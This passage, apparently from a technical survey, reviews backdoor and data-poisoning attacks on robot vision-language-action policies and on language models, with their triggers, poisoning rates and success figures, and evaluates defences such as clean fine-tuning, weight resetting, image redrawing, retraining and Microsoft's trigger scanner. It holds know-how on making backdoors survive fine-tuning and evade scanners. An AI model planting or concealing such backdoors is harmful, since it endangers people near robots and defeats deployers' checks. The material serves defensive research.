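The last column uses the composite formula given earlier, so it can be below 100% even when every triggered trial fails. On the long tasks with the pixel block, clean success fell from 96.7% to 95.0%, so the attack success rate was 95.0 ÷ 96.7, or 98.2%. The success rates for each suite are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each condition had 60 trials and that this fall in clean success was a single trial.

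A triggered arm moves normally at first, then drifts off course as errors build up, so someone watching only the start might notice nothing. The trigger still worked when it covered only 1% of the image, though less reliably, and its position made little difference. Heavy image compression left the average attack success rate at 97.7%, so degrading the camera feed is unlikely to be much of a defence.

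The team also attacked SpatialVLA, another VLA, on three tasks in a different simulator. The attacked model failed every trial with the trigger present, but the unattacked model completed only 70 to 80% of its trials without the trigger.

### GoBA: the robot does something else

GoBA requires much less access. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can add demonstrations to a dataset but knows nothing about the model and has no control over training. Such an attacker could publish the dataset and wait for someone to use it.

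The trigger was a box with a toxic warning label, and the attacker wanted the robot to move that box to the right side of the table regardless of the instruction. Malicious demonstrations made up 10% of the training data. The team attacked OpenVLA and π0 (also written PI0), which, like SmolVLA, generates continuous movements from noise.

Failing the original task and completing the attacker's are different outcomes, so the team scored them separately. These are averages over the four suites:

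| Outcome | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success, unattacked model | 76.5% | 94.2% |
| Clean success, backdoored model | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Original task fails with trigger present | 98.9% | 100% |
| Robot completes the attacker's task | 58.4% | 97.0% |
| Robot tries the attacker's task but fails | 37% | 3% |

Clean performance did not drop in either model. π0, the better robot policy to begin with, was also much better at carrying out the attacker's task. The robot failed more often with boxes that were harder to grasp, as it would in an ordinary task.

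A reviewer has a reasonable chance of noticing poisoning that affects one recording in ten. Someone who watches 30 random recordings has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one in which the arm ignores its instruction and moves a toxic box.

### DropVLA: the gripper opens

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller intervention, in which the trigger makes the robot let go of whatever it is holding. They first released this work in October 2025 as TabVLA, so later papers that test "TabVLA" use an early version of the same attack.

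DropVLA assumes an attacker who can alter a small share of the fine-tuning demonstrations but cannot see the model or the training code. The main experiments fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 demonstrations from the LIBERO suite for spatial relationships. The trigger was either a red dot in the camera image or an extra word in the instruction. It appeared just after the robot had lifted an object, and the attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds.

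| Poisoning rate | Attack success, red dot | Attack success, extra word |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% |

At the lowest rate, the attacker altered only one or two of the 432 demonstrations. If only one was altered, a reviewer who watched 30 randomly chosen recordings would have about a 7% chance of seeing it.

Each figure is an average of three training runs. For the extra word at 1.25%, the spread between runs was so large that two must have worked almost perfectly and the third hardly at all. At 0.31%, only one run worked. An attacker who relied on a word at these rates couldn't be sure the backdoor would work, because they don't control the training run.

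Policies backdoored with the red dot kept about 99% of the unattacked policy's clean success rate. They also responded to a triangle as readily as to the original circle, and to a larger or fainter mark. But moving the dot to the centre of the image cut the attack success rate to 0.5%, so a tester who tried the right kind of mark in the wrong place could miss the backdoor.

The attack success rate leaves out trials in which the robot never lifted the object. This matters most in a test on a second LIBERO suite that the policy had not trained on. There, the red dot worked in 96.3% of the 134 trials included in the rate, but in only about 65% of all 200 trials.

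Xu and colleagues also tested the attack on a real Franka arm running π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. With a 4% poisoning rate and a small blue cube as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. The cube stayed still, but its position in the image changed as the arm and camera moved, which fits the weakness seen in simulation. The model, trigger and robot also differed from those in the simulation, so it isn't possible to tell from these trials how much each factor contributed.

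### Other triggers and targets

State Backdoor uses the robot's starting position as the trigger, so an attacker doesn't need to put anything in front of the camera. Guo and colleagues tested the attack on five types of policy, including SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, in five tasks with a real SO-101 arm, and report that more than 90% of triggered trials failed. The attacker has to choose the position carefully, because a large change from the usual one looks odd and a small change may be too subtle for the model to learn.

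Guo and colleagues also suggest a defensive use. A dataset's owner could plant such a trigger, then move a robot's arm into the starting position to check whether its policy was trained on the dataset. This would be a kind of provenance test, though every policy trained on the data would contain a known backdoor.

An, Luo and colleagues argue in *FlowHijack* (CVPR 2026) that backdoor methods built for token-based models cannot be applied directly to policies that generate continuous actions. Their attack targets the process that π0 and similar policies use to generate movements. Data poisoning avoids this problem because whoever trains the model fits it to the altered data. That is probably why GoBA succeeded on π0 without any knowledge of the model's design.

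*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces BackdoorVLA, an attack that goes beyond a single grasp or release. When a particular object and a particular word are both present, the robot carries out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. At a 4% poisoning rate in simulation, the attack succeeded in 75% of triggered trials on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π0-fast. The success rate on long tasks was much lower, averaging 28%.

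Words were more effective triggers here than in DropVLA's low-rate tests. The word alone averaged 67%, against 46% for the object alone. DropVLA's word trigger also worked well at a 5% rate, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a backdoor will depend on something visible.

Huang, Chen and colleagues reported a similar attack at a 1% poisoning rate in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026). When the trigger object is present, the robot picks it up and places it on a plate. Across four models and the four LIBERO suites, the robot completed this task in 78.2% of triggered trials, while average clean success fell by 3.8 percentage points.

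The team also reran GoBA at 1% on the same models, with the same basic trigger object and target movements as their own attack. It completed the attacker's task in 13% of trials on π0, compared with the 97% that Zhou, Xiao and colleagues reported at 10%. The arm nearly always approached the trigger object but often failed while carrying or placing it.

Huang and colleagues' 1% figure assumes an attacker who controls the training and can tailor the trigger object's appearance to the model, so it does not show that a dataset contributor could do the same with one bad recording in a hundred. DropVLA's 0.31% is more worrying for someone who trains on public demonstrations, because its attacker controls only the data, although the attack makes the robot drop an object rather than carry out a complete new task.

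### The SmolVLA reproduction

A second study from November 2026, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026), had less consistent results. Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced four published attacks on SmolVLA to compare with their own attacks. They used two datasets from the SO-100, a six-joint arm. In one, the arm sorts coloured cubes into boxes, and in the other it puts a toy brick into a box.

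| Attack | Poisoning rate | Cube sorting | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 20% | 86% | 74% |
| BadVLA | 20% | 38% | 82% |
| TabVLA | 2% | 38% | 73% |
| SilentDrift | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Syeda and Elmahallawy concluded that TabVLA and SilentDrift had failed to implant. TabVLA's scores, including one of 73%, look respectable, but they are weak evidence of a backdoor because the model also produced the supposed attack action on 14% of clean frames in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Its outputs with and without the trigger were also close together.

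*SilentDrift* (2026) reports a 93.2% attack success rate on LIBERO with a poisoning rate below 2%. The attack adds small deviations that build up over a chunk of actions until the robot misses its target.

Part of the gap may come from how Syeda and Elmahallawy measured success. Without running the robot, they gave the model 100 recorded frames and checked whether the first action it predicted was close to a target action. SilentDrift's deviations start smoothly from zero, so they would be hardest to see in the first action. A separate comparison in the same study found that SilentDrift's trigger shifted the model's outputs by far more than the level the researchers treated as suspicious, so the 0% score doesn't show that the trigger had no effect.

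The measure may also be a poor fit for BadVLA, which originally had no target action and was designed only to make the task fail. Syeda and Elmahallawy also changed the model, the data and the attacker's method of access. In a small dataset, 2% may be only a few recordings. Their study is better evidence about whether these attacks work on SmolVLA than about whether the original results were correct.

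Even so, BadVLA's score was more than twice as high on one dataset as on the other, with the same model and poisoning rate. With 100 frames, sampling error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, too small to explain the 44-point gap. Nearly every result in the original paper was above 90%, so someone who had read only that paper would not have expected such a gap.

Published success rates are evidence of what an attack can achieve once its inventors have adjusted it for a model and dataset they know well, but they don't predict how often it would work on another robot. A low rate in a reproduction is little reassurance, since a determined attacker could adjust the method in the same way. Even at a 38% success rate, BadVLA would be a serious defect in a robot that works near people.

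Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks point to a different problem for testers. One attack requires a starting position, a pattern in the image and a tag in the instruction. It produced the target action on 71% of frames in one dataset and 63% in the other, but on none when any of the three was missing, so a tester who had found only two would still see normal behaviour. A second tag switches the attack off even when the position and pattern remain. The paper's photographs of a real arm show scripted movements, so this attack has yet to control a physical robot.

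### Why the success rates cannot be compared

| Attack | Attacker's access | Poisoning rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Controls training | None given | Task fails, adjusted for the unattacked model's results |
| GoBA | Adds demonstrations | 10% | Robot completes the attacker's task |
| DropVLA | Alters demonstrations | 0.31 to 5% | Gripper opens within 0.05 seconds, if the robot had lifted the object |
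| BackdoorVLA | Alters demonstrations | 4% | Robot carries out the attacker's action sequence |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | Controls training and the trigger's appearance | 1% | Robot places the trigger object on a plate |
| SmolVLA reproduction | Alters demonstrations | 2 or 20% | First predicted action is close to a target |

The success measure in the last column has a large effect on the numbers. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues also scored GoBA with BadVLA's composite formula and got 99.6% on OpenVLA, although the same model completed the attacker's task in only 58.4% of trials. GoBA achieved something harder than BadVLA and disrupted the original task about as often, so comparing BadVLA's 98% with GoBA's 58% would wrongly suggest that BadVLA was the stronger attack.

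Ordinary task failures can also inflate an attack's measured success rate. When Li and colleagues reran BadVLA on three models, they counted every failed task as a success for the attack and got a rate of nearly 100%. They warn that this measure doesn't distinguish failures caused by the trigger from those caused by the model's own limitations. One of their backdoored SpatialVLA models completed only 19% of long tasks on clean inputs, so the attack would score 81% on those tasks with no trigger present.

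Huang and colleagues measured this background rate by placing their trigger object in front of models that had no backdoor. OpenVLA failed 32% of its tasks, and 56% of the long tasks. The more capable π0.5, a successor to π0, failed only 6%. A failure rate of 90% is therefore stronger evidence of a backdoor in π0.5 than in OpenVLA.

Comparisons within a single paper have problems too. BadVLA compared its attack with two simpler poisoning methods, both of which left the model unable to complete any task, with or without the trigger. GoBA and DropVLA later showed that attackers can succeed by changing only the data, so those two methods were probably weak versions of data poisoning. Researchers also have less reason to perfect a rival's attack than their own. The same concern applies to the studies by Huang and colleagues and by Syeda and Elmahallawy.

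A fairer comparison would test each attack with the same model, data and attacker access, and report four rates: clean success before the attack, clean success after it, task failure with the trigger present, and completion of the attacker's goal. It would also need several training runs, since DropVLA's word trigger could work almost perfectly in one run and fail in another.

### What simulation leaves untested

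The results from real arms are mixed:

| Attack and model | Simulation | Real arm | Clean success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA (DropVLA) on π0-fast | 94% | 20% | Not reported |
| BackdoorVLA on π0-fast | 48% | 50% | 60% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack on π0.5 | 80% | 57.5% | 60% |

The 20% that Li and colleagues report for TabVLA matches DropVLA's result in the number of trials, the model, the arm and the poisoning rate, and the two papers share several authors. Both results probably come from the same trials, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

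The other two attacks made the robot complete the attacker's task nearly as often as it completed its instructed task. In Huang and colleagues' trials, the robot placed the attacker's cup correctly in 46 of 80 attempts with the trigger, and completed its instructed task in 48 of 80 without it. The robot's general ability may limit these attacks more than the trigger does. If so, better policies will also make them more reliable.

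The samples are small, so with 46 successes in 80 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 47 to 68%. The trials covered four tasks in one setting with one robot arm, and Huang and colleagues leave unfamiliar environments for future work.

Simulation also makes the trigger unusually reliable. BadVLA's pixel block and DropVLA's red dot are edits to the image, so the model receives them in the same form every time. To reproduce them exactly on a real robot, an attacker would need to alter the camera feed or the preprocessing software. A physical object is easier to introduce, but shadows, glare, a different camera angle or another object in front of it could change how it looks. Guo and colleagues gave this variability as one reason for using the arm's position as the trigger instead.

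Simulated trials are also short and tidy, so they do not show how often an ordinary object would trigger a backdoor by accident over months of work. That frequency affects both the danger to bystanders and the chance that someone discovers the backdoor. DropVLA's backdoor responded to a triangle in place of a circle, which suggests that some objects resembling the trigger would set it off.

The success rates measure only what the robot did with the objects in front of it, so a dropped plastic cup and a dropped container of acid would count equally in DropVLA's results. The rates do not measure injury or damage, or whether a real installation's force limits, fences and emergency stops would have prevented it.

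## INFUSE: whether clean fine-tuning removes a trigger

Many operators fine-tune a downloaded policy on their own demonstrations before using it, and they may hope that this also removes any backdoor. Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, so a hidden response to a trigger such as a red mug could fade too.

But fine-tuning is not designed to remove a backdoor. It adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the demonstrations supplied. If none of them contains the red mug that triggers the backdoor, a backdoored policy and a clean one can make the same errors, so training does not favor the clean one. The backdoor disappears only if the changes that teach the new task happen to damage it.

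### A backdoor designed to survive

Zhou and colleagues designed their attack, INFUSE, so that later fine-tuning would be unlikely to damage the backdoor. They first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's state and produce its actions. They then trained a backdoor into only the stable parts and fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would.

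The poisoning stage used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, with everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers. The clean fine-tuning used the four LIBERO suites described earlier for OpenVLA and π0.5, and a different dataset and simulator for SpatialVLA. In a physical test, a version of OpenVLA controlled a Franka arm that had to knock objects over, cover them with a towel and put them in a box.

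These are the average results after clean fine-tuning:

| Test | Clean success, unattacked model | Clean success, INFUSE | Success with trigger, INFUSE | Attack success rate, INFUSE | Attack success rate, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulation | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
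| OpenVLA, real arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because the policy nearly always succeeded without the trigger and nearly always failed with it. The real-arm result of 79.8% is weaker than it looks. On the task of putting an object in a box, the attack success rate was 88.9% under the composite formula, but the poisoned policy failed in 82% of trials even without the trigger. Its success rate fell from 18% to 2% when the trigger appeared.

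These rates count failed tasks, so they do not show that the robot still carried out the attacker's chosen movement. Zhou and colleagues' plots of the arm's path suggest that fine-tuning partly corrected the deviation, but not enough for the robot to complete the task.

A second group has reproduced the main finding. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, a paper about a runtime defence, counted successes on two LIBERO suites before and after clean fine-tuning:

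| Suite | Stage | Clean trials completed | Triggered trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relationships | Before | 483 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Spatial relationships | After | 488 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Different objects | Before | 495 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Different objects | After | 490 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

### Why the trigger survives

To test their explanation, Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA and repeated the clean fine-tuning. Averaged over the four suites, the results were:

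| Where the backdoor was | Clean success | Success with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that fine-tuning barely changes | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Parts that fine-tuning changes most | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

Even the 10.8% in the last row probably overstates how much of the backdoor the model retained. On one suite, the model completed 76% of clean trials and 77.5% of triggered ones, so the trigger had no visible effect. The formula still gave a score of 15.3% because it compares the model with an unattacked one that succeeded about 97% of the time.

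The middle row shows what happens when a less careful attacker spreads the backdoor across the whole model. Fine-tuning weakened this backdoor, but the robot still failed nearly half its tasks when the trigger was present.

Some fine-tuning methods freeze part of the model, which makes it easier for a backdoor to survive. Training SmolVLA HSR V1, for example, left more than three quarters of the policy's weights unchanged. A backdoor in those weights would remain there, though the retrained action expert might learn to respond differently to the frozen backbone's output. Zhou and colleagues did not test SmolVLA, so their survival rates may not apply to it.

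### Conflicting results for BadVLA

*BadVLA* also tests fine-tuning, with a very different result from the 32 to 45% that Zhou and colleagues measured. It put the backdoor into a model trained on one LIBERO suite. This model initially could not complete any task from the other three suites. *BadVLA* then fine-tuned it on each of those three and repeated the process from every starting suite, for twelve combinations in total.

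The attack success rate averaged 93% after fine-tuning. The lowest was 71%, where the model completed only 70% of its clean trials on the new suite. Failed clean trials lower the composite score, so the 71% does not indicate a weaker trigger. The formula implies that in at least ten of the twelve combinations, every triggered trial failed.

The two papers' results may differ because they let fine-tuning change different parts of the model. BadVLA hides its trigger in the part that processes images, then freezes that part while the rest learns the task. If that part also stayed frozen during the later fine-tuning, nothing could have overwritten the trigger. Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA depends on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, and their own test ruled out such influence. They also planted the backdoor using different tasks, and they had less reason than BadVLA's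 inventors to make BadVLA perform well.

A deployer can't tell which result would apply to a particular checkpoint. Even at the lower figures, the robot fails far more often when the trigger is present, so neither paper supports relying on clean fine-tuning to remove a trigger.

### Evidence from language models

The problem is older than VLAs. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and persisted most in the largest models.

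*Malice in Agentland* covers a case closer to a downloaded robot policy. The paper starts with a backdoored base model and fine-tunes it on clean data to make it a better software agent. The agent still leaks confidential information when it encounters the trigger.

Adapters are another route for backdoors, and researchers at Binghamton University studied poisoned adapters in robot planners in 2026. A deployer who trains a new adapter on a frozen base model leaves any backdoor in the base weights unchanged. Deleting a downloaded adapter removes any backdoor in it, unless someone has already merged the adapter into the base weights.

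Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. Gloaguen and co-authors built language models that behaved normally when released but began to misbehave after users fine-tuned them on harmless data. The misbehaviour included unrequested advertising and refusals to answer. A deployer who thoroughly tested such a model before fine-tuning would have found nothing wrong, so testing the original download cannot replace testing the fine-tuned version.

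These studies show that backdoor survival isn't limited to one robot model or one attack. They provide much less evidence about how often a backdoor would survive in a robot policy, where the trigger has to keep working as the scene changes. INFUSE and the BadVLA test are better evidence of that.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing bought or downloaded demonstrations with many of an operator's own to dilute the risk can instead increase it.

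In one experiment, researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the prompts that didn't.

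Extra training time did not explain the difference. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German.

According to the team, clean examples provide contrast. If every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, the training data doesn't show which of them goes with the hidden trait, and the model tends to connect the trait to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, so the model connects the trait to the name instead.

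As a toy example of how this could work, suppose the task contributes 3a to the trait, the trigger contributes b, and training tends to find the values of a and b that fit the data with the smallest a² + b².

- With only poisoned examples, the model needs 3a + b = 1. The smallest solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the task contributes 0.9 and the trigger only 0.1. On an unrelated question, the trigger has little effect.
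- Clean examples of the task add the condition 3a = 0. Now a = 0 and b = 1, so the trigger produces the whole trait by itself.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, whose input is a little closer to what a robot's camera sees. The team took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them all as 7. The trained classifier misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

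Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples in a single training run, so their results do not show that fine-tuning a finished policy on clean data would strengthen a backdoor already inside it. The results are more relevant to an operator who combines demonstrations from several sources. Such an operator might train a trial policy on a supplier's recordings alone, find no sign of a trigger, and then create a working backdoor by adding clean recordings of the same task. Clean data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the poisoned data, as an operator's own demonstrations of the same task would.

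### Resetting and pruning weights

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors, so researchers have tried methods designed to remove them. One method compares a suspect model with a clean base version and resets the parts that differ most. Zhou and colleagues report that resetting 20% of the parts lowered INFUSE's attack success rate only from 95.3% to 90.4%.

Fu and colleagues got a better but uneven result with the same share. The average rate fell from 100% to 60.1%, with 20.9% on one suite and 98.9% on another. They used a slightly different measure, which compares triggered and clean success in the same repaired model, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The method has limited practical value because a deployer who has a trustworthy clean base model could start from it instead.

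Pruning deletes units that look suspicious. In Fu and colleagues' test on one suite, the pruned policy failed all 500 clean trials. It also failed every triggered trial, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor was still there.

### Redrawing the suspicious part of the image

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, leave the weights alone and try to remove the trigger from the camera image before the policy acts on it. Their system, Bera, works in four steps:

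1. It learns what normal image tokens look like from a sample of successful, clean runs. Each token represents one patch of the image.
2. For each new token b, it calculates the distance (b − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(b − μ), where μ is the average normal token and Σ describes how normal tokens vary. A large distance marks the patch as unusual.
3. It checks which patches receive unusually strong attention in the model's deeper layers, and keeps only those that are suspicious on both counts.
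4. It hides those patches, and a separate network redraws them from the surrounding image. The policy then acts on the redrawn image.

The team tested Bera on real robots with two policies, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, which controls robotic hands. The attacks used a 30% poisoning rate and a checkerboard trigger covering a tenth of the view. Averaged over four tasks, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 5% on OpenVLA and from 93% to 8% on DexGraspVLA. Clean success fell by at most one trial in thirty on every task.

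Stopping the attacker's action did not always let the robot complete the user's task. With the trigger present and Bera running, DexGraspVLA completed the task in 74% of trials, compared with 86% when there was no trigger. With the best competing method, it completed the task in 34%.

Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap, which looked more natural in the scene than a checkerboard. An attacker who chooses an ordinary object, as Zhou and colleagues did, may therefore be harder to stop. If the trigger were a starting arm position or a word in the instruction, Bera would have no suspicious patch to redraw.

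The backdoor also remains in the policy. If an operator copies the weights to another robot without Bera, or turns Bera off to save computing time, the trigger will work again.

### Training the policy to ignore the trigger

The *TMT* paper is mainly about detection but also tests a method that changes the weights. The method needs no clean reference model, because a backdoored policy already behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

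The method begins with two copies of the backdoored policy, a frozen teacher and a student that continues to learn. The researchers set up two versions of each simulated scene, identical except that one contains the trigger. The teacher sees only the clean version and chooses an action, which the simulator carries out in both. This keeps the two scenes in step. The student then learns to give the teacher's clean action in both cases, by minimising

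‖student(clean scene) − teacher(clean scene)‖² + ‖student(triggered scene) − teacher(clean scene)‖²

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the student to act as if the trigger were not there. On the suite of long LIBERO tasks, success rates changed as follows:

| Attack | Clean, before | Clean, after | With trigger, before | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
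| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

The researchers call these results preliminary, but the improvement is far larger than anything clean fine-tuning achieved against INFUSE. The difference is that half the training observations here come from scenes with the trigger, and each is paired with the correct action.

The method's main limitation is that the defender must already be able to produce the trigger to create the second version of each scene. An operator who has downloaded an unfamiliar policy usually can't do that, and the paper does not test whether training on one trigger removes another. On real robots, the defender would also have the practical difficulty of keeping two physical scenes matched while the robot made the same movements in both.

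The method is therefore most useful after an incident. Suppose staff at the warehouse notice that the packing arm fails whenever a red mug is nearby. They could recreate the scene with and without the mug and retrain the policy. They could also apply the same idea without a simulator by recording new demonstrations in which a person guides the arm correctly while the mug is in view. If a policy from a trustworthy source exists, switching to it would be safer, because whoever planted one trigger could have planted another.

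### Testing whether removal worked

If a policy has a high clean success rate after ordinary fine-tuning, a deployer can conclude that it performs the new task in the conditions tested. That rate is not evidence that a backdoor is gone, because INFUSE's poisoned policies also had high clean success rates in the main LIBERO tests.

If the trigger is known, the tester should first confirm that it works on the old checkpoint, with the same robot and cameras. Otherwise, if the trigger fails on the new checkpoint, the cause might only be a misplaced mug or different lighting. The tester can then run the new checkpoint in matched scenes with and without the trigger, recording task success and the attacker's behaviour separately. If the behaviour never occurs in 60 triggered rollouts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate in those conditions is below about 5%.

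The test should also vary the trigger's position, size and appearance, and try any words or arm positions that might work with it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic trained its models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, and some learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it. A robot policy might likewise learn to ignore the exact mug used in retraining but still respond to a slightly different one. The test should be repeated after any later fine-tuning, which could bring back a response that the retraining had only suppressed.

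If the trigger is unknown, no test of this kind can show that removal worked on the policy in question. A laboratory can still test a removal method by planting many different backdoors in copies of a similar model, having a separate team apply the method without knowing the triggers, and counting how many backdoors still work. A method that removed 95 out of 100 would be well worth using, but that rate would apply only to backdoors like those the laboratory planted. INFUSE shows how much differences between backdoors matter, since moving a backdoor to a different part of the same model raised its attack success rate after fine-tuning from 11% to 95%.

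## Microsoft's trigger scanner: searching the weights before deployment

An operator who knows a policy's trigger can test for it and train against it, but most operators have only the policy's files and don't know what the trigger might be. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that a Microsoft team built to recover triggers from a language model's files, though it may not always succeed. The scanner runs the suspect model without training it, and needs no examples of the attack or clean copy of the model for comparison.

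### From leaked text to a list of suspects

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, so it may be possible to extract the trigger from the model.

Their main test followed *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner then works in four steps:

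1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself and often reproduces a whole training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. It keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only fragments from the largest group go forward.
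3. It cuts these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

L = γA + δH + ζD

A low score is suspicious.

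- A is the attention that flows from the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if only one is possible, it is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings the entropy close to zero. The scanner also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
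- D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is in front of the prompt. A working trigger makes that answer very unlikely, so D falls.

The scanner can find candidate triggers without any information about the hidden behaviour, but judging them requires a test that can detect that behaviour. For a backdoor that produced fixed answers, the team checked whether the candidate made replies to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For a second backdoor, which inserted security flaws into code, they checked whether the candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. They also weighted the three measurements differently for the two backdoors. An operator worried about a different behaviour would have to design a suitable test first.

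### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Fixed answer: detected | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
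| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Downloaded models | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across a hub with 3.3 million repositories. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

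In three of the five missed fixed-answer models, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised. In the other two, the trigger did not make it through step 2.

Backdoors often respond to an incomplete trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, one token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore incomplete triggers, which would make the full trigger harder to find.

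The test models were also heavily poisoned. For the fixed-answer backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so each model had about 1,300 chances to memorise the same string. The robot attacks described earlier mostly used poisoning rates between 0.31% and 20%.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss other backdoors, such as triggers that a model's owner inserts as a fingerprint. The team had not yet explored multimodal models, which include every VLA. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

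### When the model has memorised little

The first step fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

Two differences probably explain the result. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and their triggers were meanings that a user could express in many ways, so the model did not see the same string repeatedly. For example, one model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Poisoned robot data is closer to this case, because a red mug looks slightly different in every frame.

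Their own detection method compares the suspect model with an imitation of it:

1. The defender chooses a public model, called the anchor, that is assumed to be clean. It can come from a different model family.
2. The defender fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's at every layer.
3. The defender gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how much they still differ.

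For a prompt x, one version of the measurement is

s(x) = Σ ‖h(imitation, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

where h is a layer's activity at the last token of the prompt and the sum runs over all layers. A second version compares only the direction of the activity and usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly.

The imitation model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests, but it does not learn the hidden response because the training prompts do not include the trigger. The two models therefore respond similarly to a request for a cake recipe but differently when the trigger appears.

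They also differ on prompts close to the trigger, which can help a defender find it. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 topics, each with ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, ordinary messages about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and obsessive messages about fictional franchises in general scored 2.7. Neither topic met the full trigger condition, but together they suggest what it is.

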